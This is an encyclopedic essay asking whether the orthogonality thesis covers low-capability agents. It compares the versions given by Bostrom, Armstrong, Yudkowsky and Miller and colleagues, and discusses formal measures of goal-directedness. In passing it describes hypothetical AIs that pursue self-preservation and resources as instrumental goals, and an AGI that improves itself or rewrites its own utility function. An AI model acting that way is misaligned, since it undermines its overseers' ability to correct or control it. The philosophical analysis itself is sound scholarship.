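# Does the orthogonality thesis hold for agents of limited capability?

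## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the thesis its standard wording. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" on which agents "can freely vary". An agent with "more or less any" degree of intelligence could therefore, at least in principle, have "more or less any final goal".

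Bostrom was addressing the mistake of expecting a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, to also be wise and kind. People tend to expect this because they associate those traits with clever humans. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone is no reason to expect them, and anyone who wants a benevolent machine has to make it benevolent. Most of the argument over the thesis therefore concerns very high levels of intelligence. But the thesis is worded to cover every level, and it is not obvious that what holds for a superintelligence also holds for a machine with a few kilobytes of memory.

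### Intelligence, final goals and the graph

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is how good an agent is at finding ways to achieve an end, whatever the end is. He distinguishes this from rationality because some philosophers also apply that word to the ends themselves. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be a superb planner. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, places Bostrom's usage closer to the economist's idea of rationality than to the philosopher's. A philosopher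 may think something is wrong with a person who longs to count all the blades of grass in the world, while an economist asks only whether the person's preferences are consistent. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense also requires the agent to be good at getting what it wants.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. One of Bostrom's imaginary machines has the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It would want to travel there only because that would help it count the sand. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals only. Bostrom holds something close to the opposite about instrumental goals. He thinks sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring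 resources, because these help with almost any final goal.

Now draw a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point stands for a possible agent with that much intelligence and that goal, and the thesis is that hardly any part of the graph is empty. Beside the sand counter Bostrom puts a machine that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely, and another that maximises the number of paperclips in the part of the universe its actions can reach. Human minds would form a small, tight cluster, in which Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. The picture is a loose one, since intelligence comes in more and less while goals have no natural order, and there is no saying whether pi lies to the left of paperclips. Nothing hangs on that. What matters is that a step up or down in intelligence need not carry an agent sideways to a different goal. (Bostrom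 does allow for some exceptions, among them very unintelligent systems with very complex goals.)

### The Humean background

David Hume defended a precursor of this idea in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Reasoning can discover causes and effects, but the discovery moves a person only if he already cares about something it bears on. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic doesn't give him that desire. Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable only indirectly, when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that will not work. He therefore accepted that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not offending against reason. Philosophers now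 call the general view the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief never moves anyone without a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), this is probably still the dominant view, although Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Thomas Scanlon and others reject it.

Hume's view would protect the orthogonality thesis from what Danaher calls the motivating belief objection. According to this objection, some truths, perhaps moral ones, motivate anybody who believes them. A more intelligent agent presumably believes more truths, so above some level of intelligence every agent would share certain motives, and part of the graph would be empty. If Hume is right, the objection fails because no belief can motivate an agent by itself.

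Bostrom draws on this support but does not depend on it, and he describes other ways the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong. An agent might have the motivating beliefs but also have standing desires strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might lack those beliefs, since it could predict and plan superbly without grasping any moral fact. Or someone might build a system so alien that it pursues its given goal without anything corresponding to beliefs or desires. Danaher expects a staunch moral realist (someone who holds that there are moral facts to discover) to reject the appeal to overriding desires and argue that true moral beliefs would override those desires. He finds the point about missing beliefs harder to defeat.

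That dispute is about intelligent agents. The objection depends on the many truths an intelligent agent would come to believe, so it doesn't apply to a machine that believes almost nothing. If low capability restricts the goals an agent can have, it must do so in some other way.

### Possible agents and likely agents

The thesis concerns which agents are possible and implies nothing about which agents people will build or how hard they would be to build. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the logical possibility of nearly any pairing of goal and intelligence does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to build the intelligence. He also believes that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this is a separate claim that could be false even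 if the thesis is true.

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis at greater length. Armstrong also reads the thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Defending it therefore doesn't require showing that a single agent could become more intelligent while keeping its goal, or change its goal while staying equally intelligent. Armstrong adds that actual designers will use particular methods with particular aims, and will probably produce agents with a narrow range of goals.

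The thesis could still be true if every clever machine in the world pursued one of the same five goals, because that would show what people build rather than what they could build. Armstrong notes that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the murderous (Ted Kaczynski). He rightly treats this as only a hint, since these are a few examples from the narrow range of human minds. To refute the thesis, an opponent has to name a goal and a level of intelligence and show that no agent could have both. Armstrong thinks this is nearly hopeless for high intelligence. The opponent would have to maintain, for instance, that a human society could not build an efficient machine with that goal even if it were highly motivated and had a million years and huge resources.

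The claim that a machine could never have a certain goal is much less outlandish when the machine is weak. There are many things a pocket calculator could never do, whatever software it ran, and having certain goals may be one of them.

### Utility, reward and the ideal maximiser

Much of the formal work on agents describes a goal by means of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each outcome $o$ weighted by its probability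 given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

If the walker instead loves rain, and assigns 10 to getting wet and 0 to staying dry with free hands, then leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the walker leaves it at home. The method of choosing is the same in both cases. Armstrong observes that this picture of a rational agent already contains the orthogonality thesis, because the agent plans and calculates in the same way whatever its utility function, and a programmer could replace one function with another. He does not rest his argument on this picture, because many agents, including humans, do not have a separate utility function that anyone could replace.

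Reward is a number that an agent receives at each step, and its makers build or train the agent to make the total large. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare this to conditioning an animal with treats. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get treats, but a trainer who decides what earns one can get it to do a trick or solve a puzzle. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected total of such a signal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) attempts to specify the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true.

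When the goal is reward, it is easy to keep the goal fixed and vary the intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent on a playground slide. It gets a small reward for each step it rests at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down earns a larger reward. In their example, a climb and a slide together earn over five times as much as two steps of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the odd random move, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Both agents have the same goal, so one sits directly above the other on Bostrom's graph.

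The ideal maximiser is at the far end of this progression. It is a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value and has no limit on its computation. The "economic man" of older economics is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as having complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which is best. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) explains that perfectly rational agents do not exist in any non-trivial environment because choosing requires computation, which takes time. For example, a chess program can have a method that is certain to find the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long.

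A limited agent is one whose memory, concepts or computation fall well short of what ideal choice in its environment would require. Many authors say "bounded agent" instead. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the gap with a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows logically from what the person knows, so the theory of ideal choice requires them to bet on the right one. But someone with pencil and paper would have to compute the digit, which might cost more than the prize.

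### Capability level and resources

"Limited" can describe an agent's capability or its resources. Capability is how well the agent achieves goals across situations, judged by its performance. Resources are the memory, computing time and knowledge it has. An agent can have ample resources and still perform badly.

An agent can have far more computing power than another and still achieve less across situations in general. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, with a very basic learning program that needs far less computing power. The program keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighting each environment by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of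 the shortest program that describes it, so that simple environments count most. They argue that the learning program scores higher than Deep Blue, which can only play chess and would miss even trivial regularities elsewhere. They rely on argument because nobody can compute the measure exactly, and a measure that gave chess enough weight would reverse the ranking. They call what they measure "intelligence", but it is performance across situations, which is closer to capability level than to Bostrom's skill in reasoning.

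A warehouse full of computers that acts at random has very low capability, but it has enough memory to store a long, detailed description of a goal, which a device with a few bytes of memory could not hold. So the claim that a "dim" agent cannot have a certain goal might be true of the device and false of the warehouse, unless having a goal requires more than storing a description of it.

### Two machines

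If the orthogonality thesis holds at every level of intelligence, a very capable machine could want only paperclips, and a very simple one, not much more elaborate than a thermostat, could want a just society. At least, machines very like these would be possible. Defenders of the thesis normally argue from the paperclip machine. Bostrom writes that bizarre goals are possible "even (indeed especially)" for extremely intelligent agents, and Armstrong defends the thesis only for agents of high intelligence. Some may doubt that a mind as capable as the paperclip machine would go on caring about something so pointless, but nobody doubts that it could understand its goal.

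For limited agents, the thesis claims that for more or less every low capability level and more or less any final goal, some possible agent has both. The doubt about simple agents is that they may be unable to have some goals at all, rather than that they would come to reject them. Armstrong discusses low capability only briefly, on the ground that one can always make an agent stupider. That is true, but the stupider agent may not keep the same goal. For example, if an agent that wants a just society lost so much of its memory and so many of its concepts that it could no longer recognise a court, it might no longer want a just society.

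## Which agents and which goals the standard statements cover

Of the three best-known statements of the orthogonality thesis, only Bostrom's covers limited agents, and he makes an exception for some of them. Armstrong defends a claim about highly intelligent agents, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes one about arbitrarily intelligent agents. Without a further premise, these two claims imply nothing about unintelligent agents, so the view that a machine not much more complex than a thermostat could have a just society as its goal needs a separate argument.

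### Bostrom's three qualifications

Bostrom writes that each point on his graph of intelligence against goals represents a logically possible agent, "modulo some weak constraints", and he lists three. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, since these would need a lot of memory. To have a set of motivations at all, an agent may need to use them in making decisions, which would take processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself may not stay at the same point on the graph. For instance, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon stop being intelligent.

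The demands of memory and of decision-making could each rule out some combinations of low intelligence and complex goals, such as a very simple machine that wants a just society. Bostrom is tentative about this and does not say how unintelligent a system has to be, or how complex a motivation, before the two are incompatible.

His example of self-modification involves a highly capable agent, but something similar could happen with a limited one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, open with a story about an AGI (artificial general intelligence) that wants only paperclips and is less intelligent than a human. It sees that it would make more paperclips if it were more intelligent, so it improves itself. Nearly any goal would give an agent the same reason to do so. A self-modifying agent would therefore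 tend to stay limited only if it missed that reason or could not act on it. This is no problem for the thesis if, as Armstrong reads it, the thesis is only about which agents could exist at a given moment.

Bostrom revised the passage for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and a blog post, *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), prints the two versions together. In the book, he no longer calls the constraints weak. He still accepts that a very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, but he no longer explains this by the memory they would take up. Instead, he lists memory with processing power, and perhaps intelligence, among the things an agent needs to integrate its motivations with its decisions. So the small machine's main difficulty may be using a description of a just society rather than storing one. The remark about self-modification is largely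 unchanged, and Bostrom again warns that the qualifications should not obscure the main point.

The blog post argues that the qualifications defeat the main point rather than obscure it. Limits on memory and processing rule out innumerable goals that an agent cannot comprehend, so large parts of the graph of intelligence against goals are empty. This would refute the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Bostrom claims this only for "more or less any" level and goal, and whether that wording allows for these exceptions depends on how many goals are too complex for an agent of limited capability.

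Readers have taken "more or less" in different ways. Miller and colleagues think Bostrom is describing what we should typically expect to be possible, not a principle without exceptions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2015), in an exchange with Yudkowsky, guessed from Bostrom's other writing that he meant "merely to exclude low levels" of intelligence. If Christiano is right, the thesis was never about limited agents. But the qualifications exclude only certain pairs of a very unintelligent system with a very complex goal, and leave the same system free to have more or less any simple goal. *Superintelligence 9*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, is closer to the text in saying that simple agents may not be able to entertain some goals.

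In an online exchange, *As to “no reason to get complicated”, how would you know?*, one commenter takes Bostrom to be describing a one-way limit. An agent must be able to model a goal to some degree to hold it, so its intelligence may cap the complexity of its goals, but intelligent agents can understand simple goals perfectly well. The commenter can easily work out what a cow is trying to do, and could pursue the same ends given a mind that wanted only those. The commenter is then asked how a human could know that a superintelligence's goals would not get complicated, if humans are themselves too simple to consider highly complex goals. The question is fair, and it makes counterexamples hard to find, because if some goals are too complex for humans, nobody can describe them except indirectly.

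### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong says the literal thesis is false. One of his counterexamples is the goal of proving "the Gödel statement for the being I would be if I were more intelligent". Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. If a being reasons by such rules, there is therefore a true statement it cannot prove. An agent with this goal is trying to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove, and if the agent becomes more intelligent, the goal changes to a new statement.

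Other goals refer to the agent's own efficiency, such as wanting to be much less efficient or wanting to impress people who want it to be. Armstrong thinks an agent with such a goal could start at any level of intelligence but would not stay there long, and he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. He therefore excludes all goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. He would have had less need to exclude them at low levels of intelligence, because an agent that wants to be unintelligent already is, and one that wants to be highly intelligent can keep that goal without achieving it.

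He also leaves out goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to check each time. Which goals this excludes depends on the agent. A superintelligence could easily hold a goal that takes a megabyte to describe, but a device with a kilobyte of memory could not. The condition therefore excludes only a few extreme goals for highly intelligent agents. For limited agents, it would exclude every goal too complex for them, reducing the thesis to little more than the claim that they can have any goal they are able to hold.

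Armstrong allows impossible goals. He accepts that an agent could want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". He remarks that the agent would soon realise this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. On this view, an agent can have a goal it has no prospect of achieving, so a limited agent's inability to achieve a goal does not show that it could not have that goal.

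Armstrong's final claim is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", apart from the goals he has excluded. For agents that humans could build, he weakens the claim further, saying only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. In the draft he posted online in 2012, he made a stronger claim, that if we could build superintelligent AIs at all, we could build them with more or less any goals. The weakest rival claim in the draft was that there are some goals no superintelligence of our design could have, while in the published paper it is that there are large categories of such goals.

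None of this covers limited agents. The lowest level he treats separately is human-level AI, which does any task at least as well as an average human. In a footnote he considers including animals such as octopuses and colonies of social insects, but sets them aside because his methods could already produce their types of behaviour. Those methods would give us a human-level machine that behaves like an octopus, which leaves open whether a machine with an octopus's abilities could have a human's aims.

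### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky presents his version in the Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*. He asks us to imagine that aliens offer a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, look for a policy that produced many, and remember to harvest and eat food in the meantime. The weak form of the thesis is that, since the goal of making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent pursues it without payment. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient: "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

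The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. Suppose that an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that this defect also limited its intelligence. A paperclip maximiser would then be possible, but a superintelligence that lacked the defect and was paid to make paperclips would be better at making them.

A goal is tractable if an agent could find good actions for it with a realistic amount of computation. Yudkowsky's examples of intractable goals include making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and making a particular hash (a digital fingerprint) of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could work out how to do either, whatever the reward. He also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.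 So Armstrong's claim covers some impossible goals that Yudkowsky's does not.

Whether a goal is tractable depends on who is trying to achieve it. Yudkowsky counts a goal as tractable if we, or a superintelligent version of us, could work out what to do to achieve it. Making paperclips qualifies, and perhaps so does bringing about a just society, but neither is tractable for a thermostat.

The comparison between wanting to do something and doing it for a reward applies to limited agents only when they can understand what the reward is for. A dog will fetch a stick for a biscuit. If Yudkowsky is right, an animal no cleverer than a dog could fetch sticks for their own sake, as many dogs already seem to do. But nobody can hire a dog to bring about a just society, because the dog could not understand the offer. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that an animal of a dog's intelligence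 could want a just society.

Christiano asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents would include a very dumb search with a vast amount of computing power, or whether they also had to be very efficient. Yudkowsky replied that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which efficiency approaches 100 per cent as the system becomes more sophisticated. He also thought Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high, even if the thesis required only 50 per cent efficiency.

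Yudkowsky's test compares agents with equivalent resources, so it could be applied to small ones. For example, one could ask whether, among all possible machines with a kilobyte of memory, one whose goal is a just society could come within 5 per cent of the most efficient. Christiano's standard cannot be applied this way because it concerns only what happens as systems grow.

### Versions that depend on the environment

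Miller and colleagues find Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary", which he left out of the thesis in 2014, ambiguous. It could mean that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal, or only that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. They call these the strong and weak theses, but "every-environment" and "some-environment" are clearer names because Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms are unrelated.

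Miller and colleagues think the every-environment version of the thesis is false. Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward for being nice to it. Alice can foresee that once she has been nice, the AGI will gain nothing by giving her the reward, so she has no reason to be nice. The AGI would do better, even by its current goals, if it rewrote its utility function so that breaking a promise counted as a great loss. This would work only if Alice could see enough of the change to believe in it. So an AGI among powerful rivals may have reason to change its own goals, and how it changes them will depend on how intelligent it is. If many evenly matched AGIs compete and a slight disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect each to abandon almost all of its original utility function. They accept that the thesis holds for an AGI far more powerful than anything around it, because it need not worry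 about how others treat it.

This argument mostly does not apply to limited agents. An agent that cannot foresee what it would gain by changing its utility function, or cannot change it, cannot acquire a new goal this way, although it may not last long among those rivals.

The choice of environment also matters for limited agents because how limited an agent is depends partly on what its environment demands. An easy environment might be a country where a lamp lights up whenever society is just, and a very simple machine has two buttons that change the laws. The machine presses whichever button has kept the lamp lit in the past. On the some-environment version, this might be enough to pair very low intelligence with the goal of a just society, although the machine's goal may be only to keep the lamp lit.

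### Possible and probable

The standard statements are all about what is possible, but they use different kinds of possibility. Bostrom's agents are logically possible. Armstrong starts with agents that could exist in theory, even if they needed an absurd amount of computing power. He then asks which agents could exist in our world, and then which ones humans could build. Yudkowsky claims that a suitable agent exists among the possible designs, but accepts that particular designs may be unable to have particular goals.

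Whether a goal can accompany a given level of intelligence is a separate question from how often it does, but the name of the thesis makes the two easy to confuse. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and conclude that an agent's intelligence is no guide to its goals. This can lead them to treat the goals of a future superintelligence as a random draw from all possible goals, which would almost certainly be bad for humans. That fear may or may not be sensible, but the mere possibility of a paperclip maximiser is no evidence for it. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" can lead to the same mistake, because it can sound as if every goal were about equally likely.

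Short restatements also tend to lose the qualifications. The *orthogonality thesis* topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, pairs "any level of cognitive ability with any list of ultimate goals". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes to Bostrom the view that an intelligent agent could pursue any goal, whatever its intellectual capability, and objects that this assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence has values built into it, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect certain goals in certain creatures, but it would count against Bostrom's thesis only if no agent could become intelligent without acquiring values in some such way.

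In his 2012 draft, Armstrong offered a version of the thesis about our knowledge, which he called the Bayesian orthogonality thesis. He wrote that, as far as we know now, if we could build superintelligent AIs at all, we could give them more or less any goals. He expected this version to narrow as we learned how designers would work, and to practically collapse just before we built the first AIs, when we would know which goals were likely. A commenter objected that a Bayesian would think in probabilities rather than possibilities. The published paper does not contain this version.

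| Version | Levels of intelligence covered | Goals excluded | Kind of possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | More or less all | Perhaps very complex goals, for very unintelligent agents; perhaps goals that lead a self-modifying agent to change its intelligence | Logical |
| Armstrong, restricted thesis | High | Goals that refer to the agent's intelligence; goals of crippling complexity | Existence in theory or in our world |
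| Armstrong, weaker thesis | High | The same | What humans could build |
| Arbital, weak form | Arbitrarily high | Intractable goals; goals that dictate how the agent thinks | Existence somewhere among possible designs |
| Arbital, strong form | Arbitrarily high | The same | Existence with no difficulty beyond that of the goal |
| Miller and colleagues, every-environment version | More or less all | A few, through "more or less" | Compatibility in every environment |
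| Miller and colleagues, some-environment version | More or less all | A few, through "more or less" | Compatibility in at least one environment |
| EA Forum | All | None | Possibility in principle |
| Thesis for limited agents | More or less all low levels | A few, through "more or less" | Existence of some possible agent |

### From high levels to low ones

The logical relations between these claims are easier to see in symbols. Let $P(\ell, g)$ mean that there exists a possible agent with intelligence level $\ell$ and final goal $g$. Without its qualifications, Bostrom's thesis is that for every level and every goal there exists an agent with both:

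$$\forall \ell \;\; \forall g \;\; P(\ell, g)$$

The thesis for limited agents is the same except that $\ell$ ranges only over low levels, so Bostrom's unqualified thesis implies it. (In both cases "more or less" softens "every".) Yudkowsky's weak form is about the set $T$ of tractable goals:

$$\forall g \in T \;\; \forall \ell \;\; \exists \ell' \geq \ell \;\; P(\ell', g)$$

That is, for every tractable goal and every level, there exists an agent with that goal at that level or above. For Armstrong, let $F$ be the set of goals he allows and $h$ the level at which intelligence starts to count as high:

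$$\forall g \in F \;\; \exists \ell \geq h \;\; P(\ell, g)$$

The strong form implies the weak form, because it describes the same agents and adds that they need no special complications. The weak form implies Armstrong's claim for every goal that belongs to both $T$ and $F$, but not for the goal of disproving modus ponens, which belongs only to $F$. Armstrong's claim does not imply the weak form, since it could be true even if agents with some goal existed only up to a level a little above $h$.

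None of these claims about high intelligence implies the thesis for limited agents. The weak form lets us pick a goal and then look for an agent that has it at any level of intelligence, however high. The thesis for limited agents requires such an agent to exist at a level fixed in advance.

To see why this matters, suppose that each goal has a minimum level of intelligence, and that an agent can have the goal if and only if it is at or above that level. Keeping a room warm needs level 1, counting sand needs level 10 and bringing about a just society needs level 50. High intelligence begins at level 100, and no goal in $T$ or $F$ needs more than that. The weak form and Armstrong's claim are then both true, because every goal they cover is available to every highly intelligent agent. The strong form could be true as well. But the thesis for limited agents is false, because an agent at level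 20 cannot want to bring about a just society and an agent at level 5 cannot even want to count sand. All the arguments for paperclip-maximising superintelligences could still be sound.

A commenter under the draft that Armstrong posted proposed a reformulation that fits this world well. If a goal is an order of preference over states of the world, the commenter argued, then there are uncountably many goals, and any countable means of expression can capture only a vanishingly small minority of them. Some goals are bound to be too complex for an agent of a given intelligence. What the defenders of orthogonality are really defending, on this view, is an "Upscalability thesis": if an agent with some goal is possible, then so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. In symbols:

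$$P(\ell, g) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \ell' > \ell \;\; P(\ell', g)$$

This version has the advantage that nobody needs to say in advance which goals are simple enough, since it applies only to goals that some possible agent has. If a human could want paperclips above all else, then so could a much more intelligent agent. Repeating this step can reach any level of intelligence, provided the increases do not keep shrinking. But each step leads to a more intelligent agent, so the argument does not show that a less intelligent one could have the same goal.

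Extending the orthogonality thesis to limited agents would require a downscalability thesis, the claim that if an agent with some goal is possible, then an agent with the same goal is possible at every lower level of intelligence. Combined with any of the claims about high intelligence, this would establish the orthogonality thesis for limited agents, at least for the goals that claim covers. Armstrong remarks that one can always make an agent stupider, but this does not show that the agent would keep its goal. In the imaginary world, an agent that wants a just society loses that goal when it is reduced from level 51 to level 49.

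## When a simple system counts as having a goal

Whether an agent has lost a goal depends on what it takes to have one. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. If that is enough for it to have the goal of keeping the room warm, very simple machines can have goals. If having a goal takes more, the thermostat may have none, and the thesis for limited agents may not apply to it.

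We can judge whether a system has a goal by what it does, what it stores, or how its motivations affect its decisions. These criteria give different answers for a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a digger wasp stocking her nest and a rat pressing a lever for food.

### What the system does

Armstrong adopts a behavioural criterion in a footnote. An agent has goals if it "achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions". For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. He calls this definition somewhat informal and admits that the question is tricky.

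All four systems pass the test. The thermostat brings the room to about 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or at 15. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims roughly straight for a moment, tumbles to face a random new direction, and swims again. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it has been getting more concentrated, so it drifts towards the sugar from almost anywhere. The wasp drags her prey home from wherever she caught it, and the rat reaches the lever from any corner of the cage. But a marble also passes, since it settles at the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim. Armstrong can use a lenient test because his agents are highly intelligent and would not be mistaken for systems like the marble.

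The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a criterion that excludes the marble. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he thinks this is justified when it helps us predict. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses his examples of a falling stone and a thermostat. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. Dennett thinks the thermostat is the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works. The paper puts it on a "knife edge", because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

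A system can have a goal in Dennett's sense without planning ahead. One of AlphaGo's neural networks plays Go well just by reacting to the board. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. However, a description that helps one observer predict a system may not help another. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

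### Any behaviour maximises something

One might try to make the behavioural criterion precise by saying that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises the corresponding utility function. Without some restriction on the utility functions, every system passes. Take any system at all, and let $h^*$ be the complete history of what it observes and does. Now define a utility function that gives 1 to this history and 0 to every other:

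$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If chance plays no part, the system's behavior leads to the history $h^*$, to which $U$ assigns 1. Any other behavior would have led to a different history, to which $U$ assigns 0, so the system maximized $U$. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of system, so it applies to a stone as well as to a chess program. If chance does play a part, we can assign 1 to every history the system could produce and 0 to the rest, and its expected utility is still 1.

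A utility function that gives every outcome the same number is even easier to maximise. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites the classic result that a reward of zero at every step is consistent with any behaviour. The paper adds that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

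These results show that every system has some goal, in a very thin sense. The thesis for limited agents requires the reverse, that for more or less any goal, some simple system has it. Fitting a utility function to a thermostat's behaviour cannot show this, because we have to choose the goal first, such as a just society, and then find a system that has it. A stone meets this requirement. Its only option is to lie where it is, so that option is the best one under any utility function. The stone therefore maximises justice, paperclips and known digits of pi at the same time. If maximising a utility function is enough to have a goal, the thesis is true of stones but uninformative about them.

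### Measures of goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues try to avoid such results by turning Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. An observer starts with even odds between the two and updates on the system's behaviour. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to that behaviour, and $M_d$ is the probability that the device descriptions assign to it, then

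$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

One experiment compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was far more probable. It was also more probable when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device fell to about one in a thousand. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the necessary 36, so a system can be quite inefficient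 and still count as an agent.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Whether it counts as an agent depends partly on which explanations the observer considers. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would call it an agent, while one who assumed a single goal would find the device explanation better.

The fitted utility function causes no trouble in this experiment because it is not one of the four goals on the list. In the general version, Orseau and colleagues allow any computable goal but halve its weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A function that picks out one particular history must include a description of that history, so it explains the behaviour no more briefly than a device description would. The same weighting also makes it harder for simple systems to count as having goals. A machine that follows a short rule has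 a short device description. A goal that takes longer to describe than the rule cannot explain the machine's behaviour better, so by this standard an ordinary thermostat could not have a just society as its goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal's predictions with chance. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function $U$, they construct a family of model agents with every possible level of competence at pursuing $U$, each of which otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. For a single decision $D$ between $n$ options, made after an observation $S$, a system that behaves according to $\pi$ scores

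$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the models.

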